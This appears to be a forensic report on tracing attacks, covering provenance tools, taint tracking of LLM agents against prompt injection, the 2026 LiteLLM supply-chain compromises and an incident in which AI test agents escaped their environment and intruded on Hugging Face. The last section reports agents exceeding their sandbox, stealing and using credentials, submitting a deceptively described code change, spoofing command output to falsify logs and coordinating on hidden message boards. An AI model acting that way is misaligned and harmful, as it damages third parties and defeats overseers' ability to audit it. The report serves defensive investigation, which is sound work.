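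Lee, Zhang and Xu staged a typical case in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*. A user visited 11 websites and read 14 emails in 29 minutes, and one of the emails contained a link to a malicious program. The backward graph from that program showed 225 network connections, mostly the browser's, and any of them could have delivered it. Timing did not identify the right one, because the browser writes files some time after loading the page, and the last connection before it saved this file was to Google.

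### Units, weights and smaller logs

Their tool, BEEP, divides a process into units of work. Most long-running programs wait for an event, handle it and return to the top of a loop, and all 94 applications that Lee and colleagues examined worked this way. BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a separate node. It also logs when one pass queues work for another, as when the browser's page-loading code queues a file to be saved. In the staged attack, BEEP cut the graph from 354 edges to 23, and the graph still led back to the right email.

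An older tool that started a new segment at every network read produced a graph with 145 edges, but it lost the link between the page and the saved file, so the graph did not lead to the email. BEEP finds the loops and handovers by monitoring trial runs of each program, so it could leave a similar gap if a handover never occurs in those runs.

Other tools keep the large graph and rank its edges. NoDoze scores rare events higher because most computer activity is routine. Xiao's *DEPIMPACT* computes a weight for each edge, passes scores backward from the symptom and ranks the likely entry points. Ranking by rarity fails against an intruder who uses the system's own tools in ordinary ways. For example, an intruder may schedule a task with PowerShell, a standard Windows program, just as an administrator may.

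Loggers can also drop or merge events to save space, but this can remove the times on which the search depends. Suppose program R from the earlier example reads G at time 1, writes a file H at time 4 and reads G again at time 5. If the logger keeps only the first read, a forward search misses R, even though R's second read came after P had changed G. If the logger merges both reads into one edge lasting from time 1 to time 5, the search correctly includes R but wrongly includes H, which R wrote before it read the changed G.

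Some loggers record only writes and attach to each write a list of what the process had read by then. Such a log may not show that a program read a secret file if the program wrote nothing afterwards. This is a serious omission for an investigator who wants to know which files an intruder accessed.

### Minos

*MINOS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, July 2026) uses several language-model agents to decide which edges matter. A planner proposes what the attacker probably did just before the events already found. A second agent turns the proposal into a database query and counts the matches before fetching them. If there are more than 50, the planner has to narrow the search. For each event that comes back, one model gives reasons to think it was malicious, another gives reasons to think it was innocent, and a third decides. The last agent keeps a running summary of the attack.

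Wang and colleagues compared Minos with NoDoze, DepImpact and a single agent with the same search tools on 14 attacks from public datasets. Recall is the share of an attack's edges that a method found, and precision is the share of the edges it returned that belonged to the attack. The attacks had 24 edges on average.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Edges returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoDoze | 0.72 | 0.14 | 129 |
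| DepImpact | 0.66 | 0.24 | 68 |
| Single agent | 0.40 | 0.15 | 120 |
| Minos | 0.92 | 0.64 | 35 |

On a typical attack, Minos therefore found about 22 of the 24 edges and added 13 that did not belong. An analyst can check the resulting 35 or so edges by hand. Minos took about 21 minutes per attack, while the two statistical tools took seconds. In its worst case, it found six of eight edges because it concluded too early that it had reached the start of the attack.

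These figures probably overstate how well Minos would perform in practice. Every run started from the last malicious event in the answer key, so the test does not show how Minos handles a false alarm, which is how many investigations begin. The underlying model's training data may also have included descriptions of these public attacks. The result also depends heavily on the model. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with a smaller Qwen model for everything except the database queries, precision fell to 0.33.

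### When the process is an agent

A language-model agent is an extreme case of a long-running process. The model computes each token from all the text before it, so every document the agent reads in a session could influence every later action. Splitting the session into steps helps little, because each step uses the accumulated text.

The operating system's log also doesn't record why an action happened. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a file. The log shows the same deletion whether the user asked for it or the agent followed an instruction hidden in a document.

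Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built a program called NeuroTaint to find the source of such actions after the event. It looks for three kinds of influence, which their test scenarios illustrate:

- **Content, possibly reworded.** A web page tells a research agent to put a confidential patient note in its memo, but in polished language. The patient's diagnosis reaches the memo although no sentence of the note does.
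- **Decisions.** A poisoned search result tells an agent to send its findings to an outside address before running any code. The agent picks a different tool because of what it read.
- **Memory.** An agent stores a confidential financial forecast on Monday. On Thursday, in a new session, it retrieves the forecast and puts it in a report.

The second example is less clear-cut than the paper suggests. The attacker's address appears in both the search result and the agent's action, so comparing the two texts might have caught it.

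### Rebuilding influence from an agent's log

NeuroTaint needs a log of the agent's tool calls, their results, its memory use and its written reasoning. The user lists the sources, which are tools that may return an attacker's text, such as a web search, and the sinks, which are tools that can do damage, such as one that sends email. NeuroTaint then builds a graph of the tool calls and checks which sources influenced each use of a sink.

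Memory is the easiest of the three to handle. When the agent stores text, NeuroTaint saves a label with it identifying the original source. The label comes back when the agent retrieves the text, even in a later session, and connects Thursday's report to Monday's document.

NeuroTaint looks for content from each source in the text that the agent passed to the sink. It first checks for a random code it attached to the source. If the agent copied the code along with the text, the match is certain. It then checks whether at least 15% of the shorter text also occurs, in the same order, in the longer one. For reworded text, it uses a small language model to turn both passages into vectors that represent their meaning, and measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. A score of 0.60 or more normally counts as a match. Since one malicious sentence barely affects the score of a long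 web page, NeuroTaint also cuts the page into pieces and compares each separately.

If none of these checks finds a match, NeuroTaint tests whether the source influenced the agent's decision. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the same action. If the model answers no, NeuroTaint reports the source as an influence.

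That answer is a prediction, because NeuroTaint does not run the agent again. It also removes only one source at a time, which an attacker could exploit by planting the same instruction on two web pages. With either page removed, the agent would presumably still follow the instruction on the other, so the test would identify neither page as a cause.

### Accuracy on 400 scenarios

Cai and colleagues found no existing test that labelled which sources had influenced which actions, so they wrote one with 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of the scenarios, a source was supposed to influence a sink. NeuroTaint found 187 of these and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200 scenarios, for a recall of 0.935 and a precision of 0.921. In ten of the 13 cases it missed, the agent had reworded the content, often several times, or stored it for later. The other three involved decisions. Most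 false alarms came from outputs that were merely on the same topic as the source or that repeated facts the model already knew.

FIDES, an older program, did little better than chance, with a precision of 0.505 and a recall of 0.540. But it was designed to enforce rules about which tools may pass data to which others, while the new test scores programs on finding the actual influence. On two established tests of unsafe agent behaviour, the two programs scored almost the same.

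As with the backdoor scanner, precision would be much lower in ordinary use. At the rates in the test, an audit of 100,000 agent runs with 100 harmful flows would produce about 94 real alarms and roughly 8,000 false ones. The number of false alarms might be lower, since some of the harmless test scenarios were deliberately difficult. Cai and colleagues suggest having a second model review the alarms. The best reviewer they tried removed all 16 false alarms in the test, but also 8 of the 187 real ones.

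The main test of NeuroTaint used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly weak model, as the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, recall fell to 0.547. Much of this drop is probably due to the stronger agent refusing to carry out attacks, since the test counts a scenario as a miss even if the harmful action never happened. This makes it hard to tell how well NeuroTaint would trace attacks that succeed against a strong agent.

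*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports another weakness of comparing texts. Its program blocks an agent's actions while the agent runs, partly by checking whether they contain protected data. The program failed to stop an action whose parameters contained the data in rewritten form. In six of eleven harmless file-processing tasks, it also refused at least one step, because legitimate work often involves copying text.

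### What the survey found missing

The June 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) suggests that these problems are common. It reviewed 71 works on recording and tracing what agents do, including 26 benchmarks or datasets, and none of the benchmarks tests the complete chain. For example, a benchmark that tests whether sources support an agent's claims rarely includes correct answers for how the agent's memory or tools contributed. A tracing tool can therefore do well on every tested link and still fail to connect them.

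The survey also classifies edges by the evidence for them. A log can directly record that an agent called a tool, but investigators have to infer whether the agent would have acted differently without a certain document, or whether one agent in a team caused the others' mistake. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than either a record or an inference, because a model may cite a passage it did not use. NeuroTaint's graph mixes recorded and inferred edges, so an investigator who presents it as evidence should say which are which.

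None of the descriptions reviewed in the survey establishes that later changes to a trace would be detected. The survey covers works found by following citations from 15 starting points, so systems that detect such changes may exist elsewhere. The gap matters because the company that keeps the log is often the one under investigation.

### Protecting the log

Every search depends on a complete log. If an intruder deletes the event at time 3 in the first example, the forward search stops after finding P, and G and Q appear unaffected, like R.

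King and Chen ran the honeypot inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and kept the log outside, where an intruder in the virtual machine could not reach it. They also suggest sending the log to another computer. Append-only storage, which accepts new entries but refuses changes to old ones, gives similar protection if the operator also prevents the intruder from getting administrator rights over it.

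A log can also be made tamper-evident, so that changes are possible but leave a sign. The usual method is to give each entry a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the new entry and H is the hash function. If someone deletes the third entry, every later hash changes. An intruder who controls the machine could simply recompute them all, so the machine has to send its latest hash regularly to a computer he does not control. If it does this once a minute, he can secretly rewrite at most the last minute of the log. The saved hash proves that someone changed the entries but cannot restore them, which requires a remote copy of the log itself.

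Neither method can ensure that an entry is true or record an event that the logger missed. In all 63 scenarios on each of two platforms, AGATE rebuilt the same graph from its append-only record as it had shown during the run. But it records only the agent's tool calls, and one call can start a program or change a remote service in ways that AGATE doesn't record. With BackTracker, an intruder who takes over the operating system can then act without leaving a record. The entries from before the takeover remain reliable, but investigators have to treat everything the intruder could have reached afterwards as exposed.

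## A poisoned software package: the LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that AI services worldwide install. No single log covered the damage, so each company had to work out from its own records whether it had run either version and what the attackers had taken.

### Why a thief wants this package

LiteLLM gives programs a single way to call more than 100 language model providers (SiliconANGLE, *Forcepoint details TeamPCP supply chain attack*, 2026). The travel company could use it to send chats to one provider and translations to another without writing separate code for each. A company can also run LiteLLM as a gateway, a server that forwards requests from all the company's programs. The gateway needs a credential for every provider it calls, so a thief who breaks into it can steal them all. The same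 machine may also hold cloud keys and database passwords.

Most users get LiteLLM from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python packages. The installer, usually pip, fetches the newest version unless the user specifies another.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The attack began with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. According to Snyk's *Trivy GitHub Actions Supply Chain Compromise*, attackers stole credentials from the Trivy project on 1 March. On 19 March a group known as TeamPCP used them to release a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. The group also redirected 75 of the 76 version tags on trivy-action, an add-on that runs Trivy in automated builds on the code-hosting site GitHub, to malicious code. A tag is a label for a particular state of the code, and the project's owner can move it. Builds that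 used the tag of an old, trusted version therefore got the attackers' code. Snyk estimates that the exposure lasted about 12 hours, from 17:43 UTC.

LiteLLM's build system, the machines that automatically test and publish each release, ran the scanner Trivy as a safety check. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* found that the build system always installed the newest Trivy and never compared the file with a known hash. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), add that all the build steps shared one environment, which stored the passwords for publishing on PyPI as fixed settings, so the malicious scanner could read them.

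The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52, according to FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported it to PyPI. Both versions collected credentials and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address that does not belong to LiteLLM. The malicious code in 1.82.7 was in the gateway. Version 1.82.8 also had a startup file, litellm_init.pth, which Python runs every time it starts, even for programs that don't use LiteLLM.

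Accounts differ on how the two versions reached PyPI. The security company CloudSEK, quoted by Cyber Daily, says LiteLLM's own build produced and published them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers apparently bypassed the build system and uploaded the files directly, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also attributes the release to a stolen publishing token. LiteLLM and PyPI are better placed to know. The difference matters because some defences work only against a direct upload.

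Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that on 27 March the attackers published two malicious versions of telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services. PyPI traces both the LiteLLM and telnyx attacks to the Trivy compromise, so the attackers may not have needed anything stolen through LiteLLM to compromise telnyx. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to help train AI models, was one confirmed downstream victim. OffSeq's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* dates the first public confirmation by any victim to about 1 April.

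### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, and many later reports repeat this figure. PyPI says they were available for 2 hours 32 minutes. It received the first complaint 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and took another 1 hour 12 minutes to quarantine them. LiteLLM's figure would mean that PyPI quarantined the packages before anyone had complained. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) gives at least two hours, which is consistent with PyPI's account.

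PyPI's figure is the one to use because PyPI runs the store and imposed the quarantine. Counting from 10:39, the window closed at about 13:11 UTC. LiteLLM's advice to users is safer than its own estimate. It advises them to check everything they installed up to 16:00, by which time the packages had been deleted.

### Was a particular company affected?

Even if the travel company's developers never chose LiteLLM, they may still have installed it, because other packages depend on it. SOCRadar (2026) lists several that could install it, including MLflow and CrewAI, two popular tools for building AI systems.

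The company might first check which version is installed now. LiteLLM initially suggested running "pip show litellm", but pip is itself a Python program, so on a machine with 1.82.8 this command would start the malware again. LiteLLM warned users about this problem when attackers poisoned the package a second time, in October 2026, as IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports. Searching the disk for litellm_init.pth with an ordinary file command is safer, but finding nothing does not rule out 1.82.7, which lacked that file.

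Checking the currently installed version also doesn't help with machines that no longer exist. Many companies build software on temporary machines and delete them minutes later, so they need to check their lock files and build logs for those machines. A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package a program should use. If the build installed only the versions in a lock file from before 24 March, it did not fetch either bad version. If there was no lock file, the build log may contain a line such as "Successfully installed litellm-1.82.8".

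LiteLLM published user-contributed scripts that search a company's build logs for such lines, but the GitHub version can miss affected builds. Its preset search ends at 12:44 UTC, 27 minutes before the quarantine. At the average rate, about 21,000 downloads of the bad versions took place in those minutes. LiteLLM tells users to adjust the times, but someone who changed only the date would miss builds from that period. The script also looks for the package name followed by a hyphen or a single equals sign, which matches pip's messages but not "litellm==1.82.8", the form that another popular installer, uv, prints. If GitHub has deleted a log or refuses access to it, the script skips it and can still report "No matches found", even though a build without a log still counts as exposed.

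Suppose the travel company finds that a build installed 1.82.8 at 11:15. Any later Python program on that machine would have run the malware, so the machine was affected. The company then needs to find out whether credentials left it. A firewall record of a connection to models.litellm.cloud would be strong evidence that they did. If the company keeps complete records of outbound traffic and finds no such connection, the theft probably failed. If it keeps no such records, it has to assume the theft succeeded.

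According to VPN Central's *Hackers hijacked Trivy GitHub Actions to steal CI/CD secrets*, Aqua warned that if the Trivy malware could not reach the attackers' server, it uploaded the stolen data to a repository called tpcp-docs in the victim's own GitHub account. A company that ran Trivy should also look for a repository with that name.

Finally, the company has to check whether anyone used the stolen credentials. Cloud providers can record each use of a key, and the investigator searches these records for unfamiliar addresses or requests that the company's programs never make. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) recommends starting the search from 24 March. A company that also ran Trivy should start from 19 March, when the attackers could first have stolen its keys.

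### What the published counts measure

The published figures range from about 2,000 to three million because they measure different things. Sonatype's three million is the normal number of LiteLLM downloads a day. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two bad versions. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute, which would be about 260,000 in 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of installs fetched whatever version was latest.

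The number of downloads does not equal the number of victims. A build system that runs fifty times may download the package fifty times, while a single download copied into a container image (a ready-to-run bundle of software) can end up on a hundred servers. A figure of about 500,000 data thefts, many of them possibly duplicates, is too indirect to rely on because it comes from BleepingComputer by way of The Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by a language model.

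In August 2026 CloudSEK published a reconstruction of the attack based on the data the attackers stole. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CloudSEK obtained about 434,000 files of captured data and logs through confidential sources and judged that they came from this campaign. CloudSEK, however, describes 434,000 build pipelines as "potentially exposed", and CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* also gives the number as a count of pipelines. CloudSEK's figure is almost certainly a count of files, because Hudson Rock, another security company, obtained a 153-gigabyte archive containing 433,909 files. One pipeline can produce many files. The two companies probably had the same collection, so Hudson Rock's analysis is a useful second reading but does not independently confirm where the files came from.

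Hudson Rock searched the files for email addresses and server names to identify their owners. It linked 118,829 files, or 27% of the total, to 2,488 company domains, an average of 48 files each. This method can point to the wrong company. One file contained an email address from the radio company SiriusXM, but the server names showed that it came from a subsidiary, AdsWizz. StepSecurity (2026) counted CloudSEK's data again and found 2,186 organisations and 78,330 distinct secrets. So the "over 2,100" and "over 2,500" in news reports are different counts of what appears to be the same material. The true number of organisations could be higher than either, because nearly three quarters of the files have no known owner.

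In the table, a robbed system is one that the attackers took data from.

| Figure | What it counts | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million a day | Normal downloads of all versions | Systems that might have been exposed |
| Over 119,000 | Downloads of the two bad versions | Exposed systems, with repeats; touched if the code ran |
| About 500,000 | Reported thefts, with possible duplicates | Robberies, not separate systems |
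| About 434,000 | Stolen files | Robberies, often several files from one system |
| 2,488 | Company domains named in the files | Robbed organisations, if the matching is right |
| 2,186 | Organisations in a recount | The same |

Not all of these thefts happened through LiteLLM. StepSecurity dates the data to 19–24 March, but the malicious LiteLLM versions existed only on the last of those days, so anything stolen earlier must have come through Trivy or another route. Corgea (2026) makes a similar point and adds that the counts don't show that the attackers used every credential. Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches* links six later break-ins to the stolen data, but it reconstructs the paths the attackers likely took, which is weaker evidence than a finding by the victims' own investigators.

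### Why deleting the package is not enough

A stolen key works until its owner revokes it, even if the malware that copied it has been deleted. The malware could also leave programs behind, and ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* lists several files and services to look for. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as stolen and to rotate it, which means issuing a new one and revoking the old one. This is the right rule, even though some of those credentials were probably exposed but not stolen, because few companies can tell which files the malware read.

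Rotating stolen credentials in the wrong order can leave the thief with access. Suppose a thief has the travel company's database password and an administrator's key that can read all the company's passwords. The company replaces the database password at ten o'clock and revokes the administrator's key at eleven. Between ten and eleven, the thief can use the key to read the new password, which will still get him into the database after eleven. The company should have revoked the administrator's key first.

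Something like this reportedly happened at Aqua after the break-in of 1 March. Reco says the company did not revoke all the old credentials when it issued new ones, and the attackers captured the replacements. PipeBreach says the attackers created new tokens through a service account that still worked and kept their access for 18 days. CloudSEK says only that Aqua had rotated a token without completely revoking it. These outside accounts differ on the mechanism but agree that some old access still worked after the clean-up. If they are right, a complete rotation in early March would have stopped the later attack on LiteLLM, at least by this route.

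A later compromise of LiteLLM began with a simpler mistake. On 27 May 2026, an employee accidentally published the master key to an experimental platform for running coding agents. Jensen and Wang (2026) recount in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the team quickly noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation. But nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used it to enter the platform and found a token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker used that token to steal two engineers' tokens, and on 21 October published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

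The October attack also shows how little time victims have. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours. A company that waits a week for an investigation to finish before rotating its keys is probably too late.

### Which defences would have broken the chain

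Pinning means telling the installer to use a fixed version. If LiteLLM had pinned Trivy to an older version, its build would not have installed 0.69.4, and the attackers could not have stolen the publishing credentials this way. Users of trivy-action needed a stricter pin because the attackers had moved its tags. These users had to specify a commit hash, which identifies one state of the code and cannot be moved to another. LiteLLM says pinning also protected users of its official container image in March, because the image used a fixed list of dependencies.

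A company that pins every package version still has to update eventually, and it might do so while a malicious release is available. PyPI therefore recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases younger than a chosen age, such as three days. A three-day cooldown would have avoided both the LiteLLM and telnyx compromises, since PyPI quarantined the LiteLLM versions after two and a half hours and the telnyx versions after 3 hours 42 minutes. However, a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless someone makes an exception for them. It also protects users only if the malware is found during the wait, though the discovery doesn't have to come from a victim. Sonatype says its automatic scanner flagged the LiteLLM files within seconds.

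Short-lived publishing credentials would have blocked a different step of the attack. PyPI can issue a project's build system a token just before each release, and the token soon expires. If LiteLLM had used this method, the malicious scanner would have found no permanent PyPI password to steal. A malicious program in the build could still use a fresh token while it was valid, so the scanner and the publishing step also need separate environments. LiteLLM adopted short-lived tokens and separate environments after the attack.

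A signed build record shows which workflow built a file and from which source code. It would not have stopped the upload on 24 March, but the bad versions would have lacked a valid record from LiteLLM's build system. That would have protected only users whose installers refused files without such a record. If CloudSEK were right that the normal build produced the bad versions, those versions could have had a valid record too.

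In October an attacker got past most of these measures. By then LiteLLM was using isolated build steps, short-lived credentials and signed images. The attacker used the owner's token to point the release system at a copy of the project under a nearly identical name. LiteLLM (2026) admits that its own pipeline then "built, signed and published" the malware. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in the office, but earlier that week the company had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could publish. The attacker had enough stolen tokens to pose as two engineers. Jensen and Wang concede that the owner's token would have let him remove the rule anyway.

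The build record for the container image did contain the evidence. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the record listed the image's source as "Berri-AI/litellm", whereas the real project is "BerriAI/litellm", without the hyphen. A program that only checked for a valid signature would have accepted the image, but comparing the source name with the expected one would have led the program to reject it.

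In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with a method that needs no stored key. This prevents theft of the key, but the October attacker didn't need to steal it, because the pipeline signed his release. Simpler defences would have worked better. The bad release was on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes, so users with a lock file or a three-day cooldown would never have installed it.

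## The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026: reconstructing what was touched

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the website for sharing models. Hugging Face noticed an intruder without knowing whose it was, while OpenAI saw strange activity on its own servers but did not know that the activity had reached another company. On 20 July, a week after the agents lost access to Hugging Face, the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same incident.

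The investigators had much better records than the victims of the LiteLLM compromise had, because the agents left long logs of what they did. But the agents controlled some of the machines that held those logs, and a few agents had practised falsifying them.

### How Hugging Face rebuilt 17,600 actions

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and it detected the intrusion from several signals taken together, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. Co-founder Thomas Wolf told a conference in Helsinki in November that the security team first saw many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy. The team soon concluded from the way the attempts ran in parallel that this was not an ordinary human attack, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

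The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut them off on Monday. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that no signal reached a responder that quickly that weekend.

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July, and Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The company recovered about 17,600 actions that took place between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters.

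Hugging Face's responders reconstructed the agents' actions from the agents' own logs. The agents had taken over a server that a customer of another company was renting and used it as a base. While shutting the agents out, the responders copied some of the logs from that server. They matched the log entries to commands and compared them with Hugging Face's records from its dataset servers.

Hugging Face would have missed the preparations without the outside server. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. More than a quarter of them took place before the day the agents got into production. The reconstruction still starts too late, because the surviving log begins on 9 July and OpenAI later found that the agents had reached the internet on 8 July.

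The agents had also cut many of their payloads into pieces and encrypted them, so Hugging Face needed a language model to help decipher them. It first tried leading commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator pasting in attack commands from an attacker writing them.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

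### What the reading models got wrong

A language model can misread a log, and Hugging Face's summary gives no error rate for GLM-5.2. The best evidence comes from a second investigation, by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the text. They too ran into safety filters, until OpenAI switched them off.

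One analysis agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one intruding agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to check the first, replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other intruding agents had approved the change.

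Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them on purpose, since agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have.

A false log would have misled even a reader who made no mistakes. The agents had learned to run a different command from the one shown in the transcript. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small, obvious trials. But the automatic search had missed some, including one by the agent that set up the main message board, and a more careful forgery would have been harder to find.

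Hugging Face had a similar problem, because its main log came from an outside server that the agents controlled. Comparing that log with the company's own records could expose false entries about actions inside Hugging Face, but not about actions the agents took only on that server.

People can check samples of an automatic reconstruction by hand. Suppose an analyst rereads 300 of the 6,280 clusters, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes. By the 3/n rule for clean test runs, up to 1% of the clusters, or about 63, could still be wrong, and one of those could be where the intruder created a way back in. A random sample is therefore enough to estimate how the agents spent their time, but someone should read every cluster that involves a new account, a key or a change to code.

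Sampling can also test whether a log is complete, if two separate records exist. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the messages. But many transcripts had gaps, so the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

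### What the agents touched and changed

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, lists the damage in more detail than Hugging Face does, although Hugging Face was the victim. The table's entries on customer datasets and on clean software come from Hugging Face, and the rest come from OpenAI. In the table, a dataset worker is a server that processes the datasets people upload, and a cluster is a group of servers managed together.

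| Part of Hugging Face | State | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 54 destinations on the system that manages its servers | Exposed | An agent listed them with a stolen credential |
| 41 dataset workers | Touched and altered | Agents ran commands, and on many of the workers a control program |
| Production credentials | Touched | Agents copied them and used some |
| Four private code repositories | Touched | Agents downloaded them |
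| Five customer datasets | Touched | Agents read their contents |
| Two connected clusters | Altered | Agents started new programs there |
| One private code repository | Altered, then restored | Agents submitted a change, which nobody merged |
| Container images and published packages | Found clean | Hugging Face checked them |

The stolen credentials covered the company's private network, several cloud services, its code and its internal messaging. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* adds that the agents read an internal database. Although nobody merged the agents' change, submitting it triggered an automatic build that ran their code and contacted an outside address.

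Most of the 17,600 actions failed, so the figure measures effort rather than damage. Adrien Carreira, one of the Hugging Face employees who worked on the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud services as a dry run, in which the service simulates the action without carrying it out. A successful dry run in the log can therefore show that a part was exposed, because the agents could have destroyed it, but not that they altered it.

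On 16 July, Hugging Face said it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. For public models, datasets and Spaces (small programs that users host on the site), it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. The first statement is stronger, because verifying a file normally means comparing it with a good copy or rebuilding it. By 27 July, the company was firmer about the second group as well, saying that no customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected apart from the five datasets.

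OpenAI's report complicates this slightly. It describes agents that reused a public dataset repository on Hugging Face to store private data they had taken, but it does not name the repository's owner. The two accounts agree if the agents had set up the repository themselves. But if it belonged to one of the users whose leaked credentials the agents had found, then they altered at least one customer's repository.

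The agents took production credentials and four private repositories, so Wolf's November statement that they stole no critical information can only be true in a narrow sense.

### How two investigations became one

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July after reading its announcement, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. The later written report is probably more reliable on the date.

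On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about unusual requests involving Artifactory, a software package server that OpenAI ran for its agents. Nothing in the alarm pointed to Hugging Face, but the responders found that the agents had been storing files in an account on an outside platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The files included credentials for Hugging Face.

On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion into its own systems. It had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

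The server name is the strongest of the three matches, because an unrelated intruder at Hugging Face would have had little reason to mention OpenAI's package server. The two credentials would be much better evidence if they existed only inside Hugging Face's production systems than if they had leaked publicly, but OpenAI does not say which kind they were. Different intruders can find the same leaked credential, and the agents had found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a single public dataset. The Organization 1 account is also imperfect evidence, because the agents got into it with a leaked credential that others could have found.

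An investigator should check whether one cause could explain more than one of the three coincidences before multiplying their odds. A public list of leaked passwords might explain the first two matches, but it would not explain the third.

The timing also supports the link. Wijk and colleagues saw in the transcripts that the agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July, the day Hugging Face says it cut them off. Neither company had used this evidence when it made the connection.

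Hugging Face's 16 July announcement listed no server names or accounts that other companies could search for in their logs. If Hugging Face already knew about the Artifactory server by then, sharing its name with OpenAI on 17 July could have connected the cases three days earlier.

### The alerts of 27 June and 5 July

OpenAI had received warnings before the agents reached Hugging Face. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected systematic probing of its research network. Responders traced the probing to agents taking ExploitGym, a test that requires them to exploit known software flaws. The responders saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.

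Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents made Artifactory unavailable, and on 5 July OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert. This time the responders found an unauthorised account and plugins that could run commands, which meant the agents had administrator control of the server. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws. It reported the vulnerability to JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, on 6 July, and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board on 8 July, three days before they broke into Hugging Face's production servers.

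OpenAI says that when the second alert came, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance. But the staff who responded on 27 June had seen it, and another internal team had noticed in late May that agents were using a message board and getting forbidden internet access.

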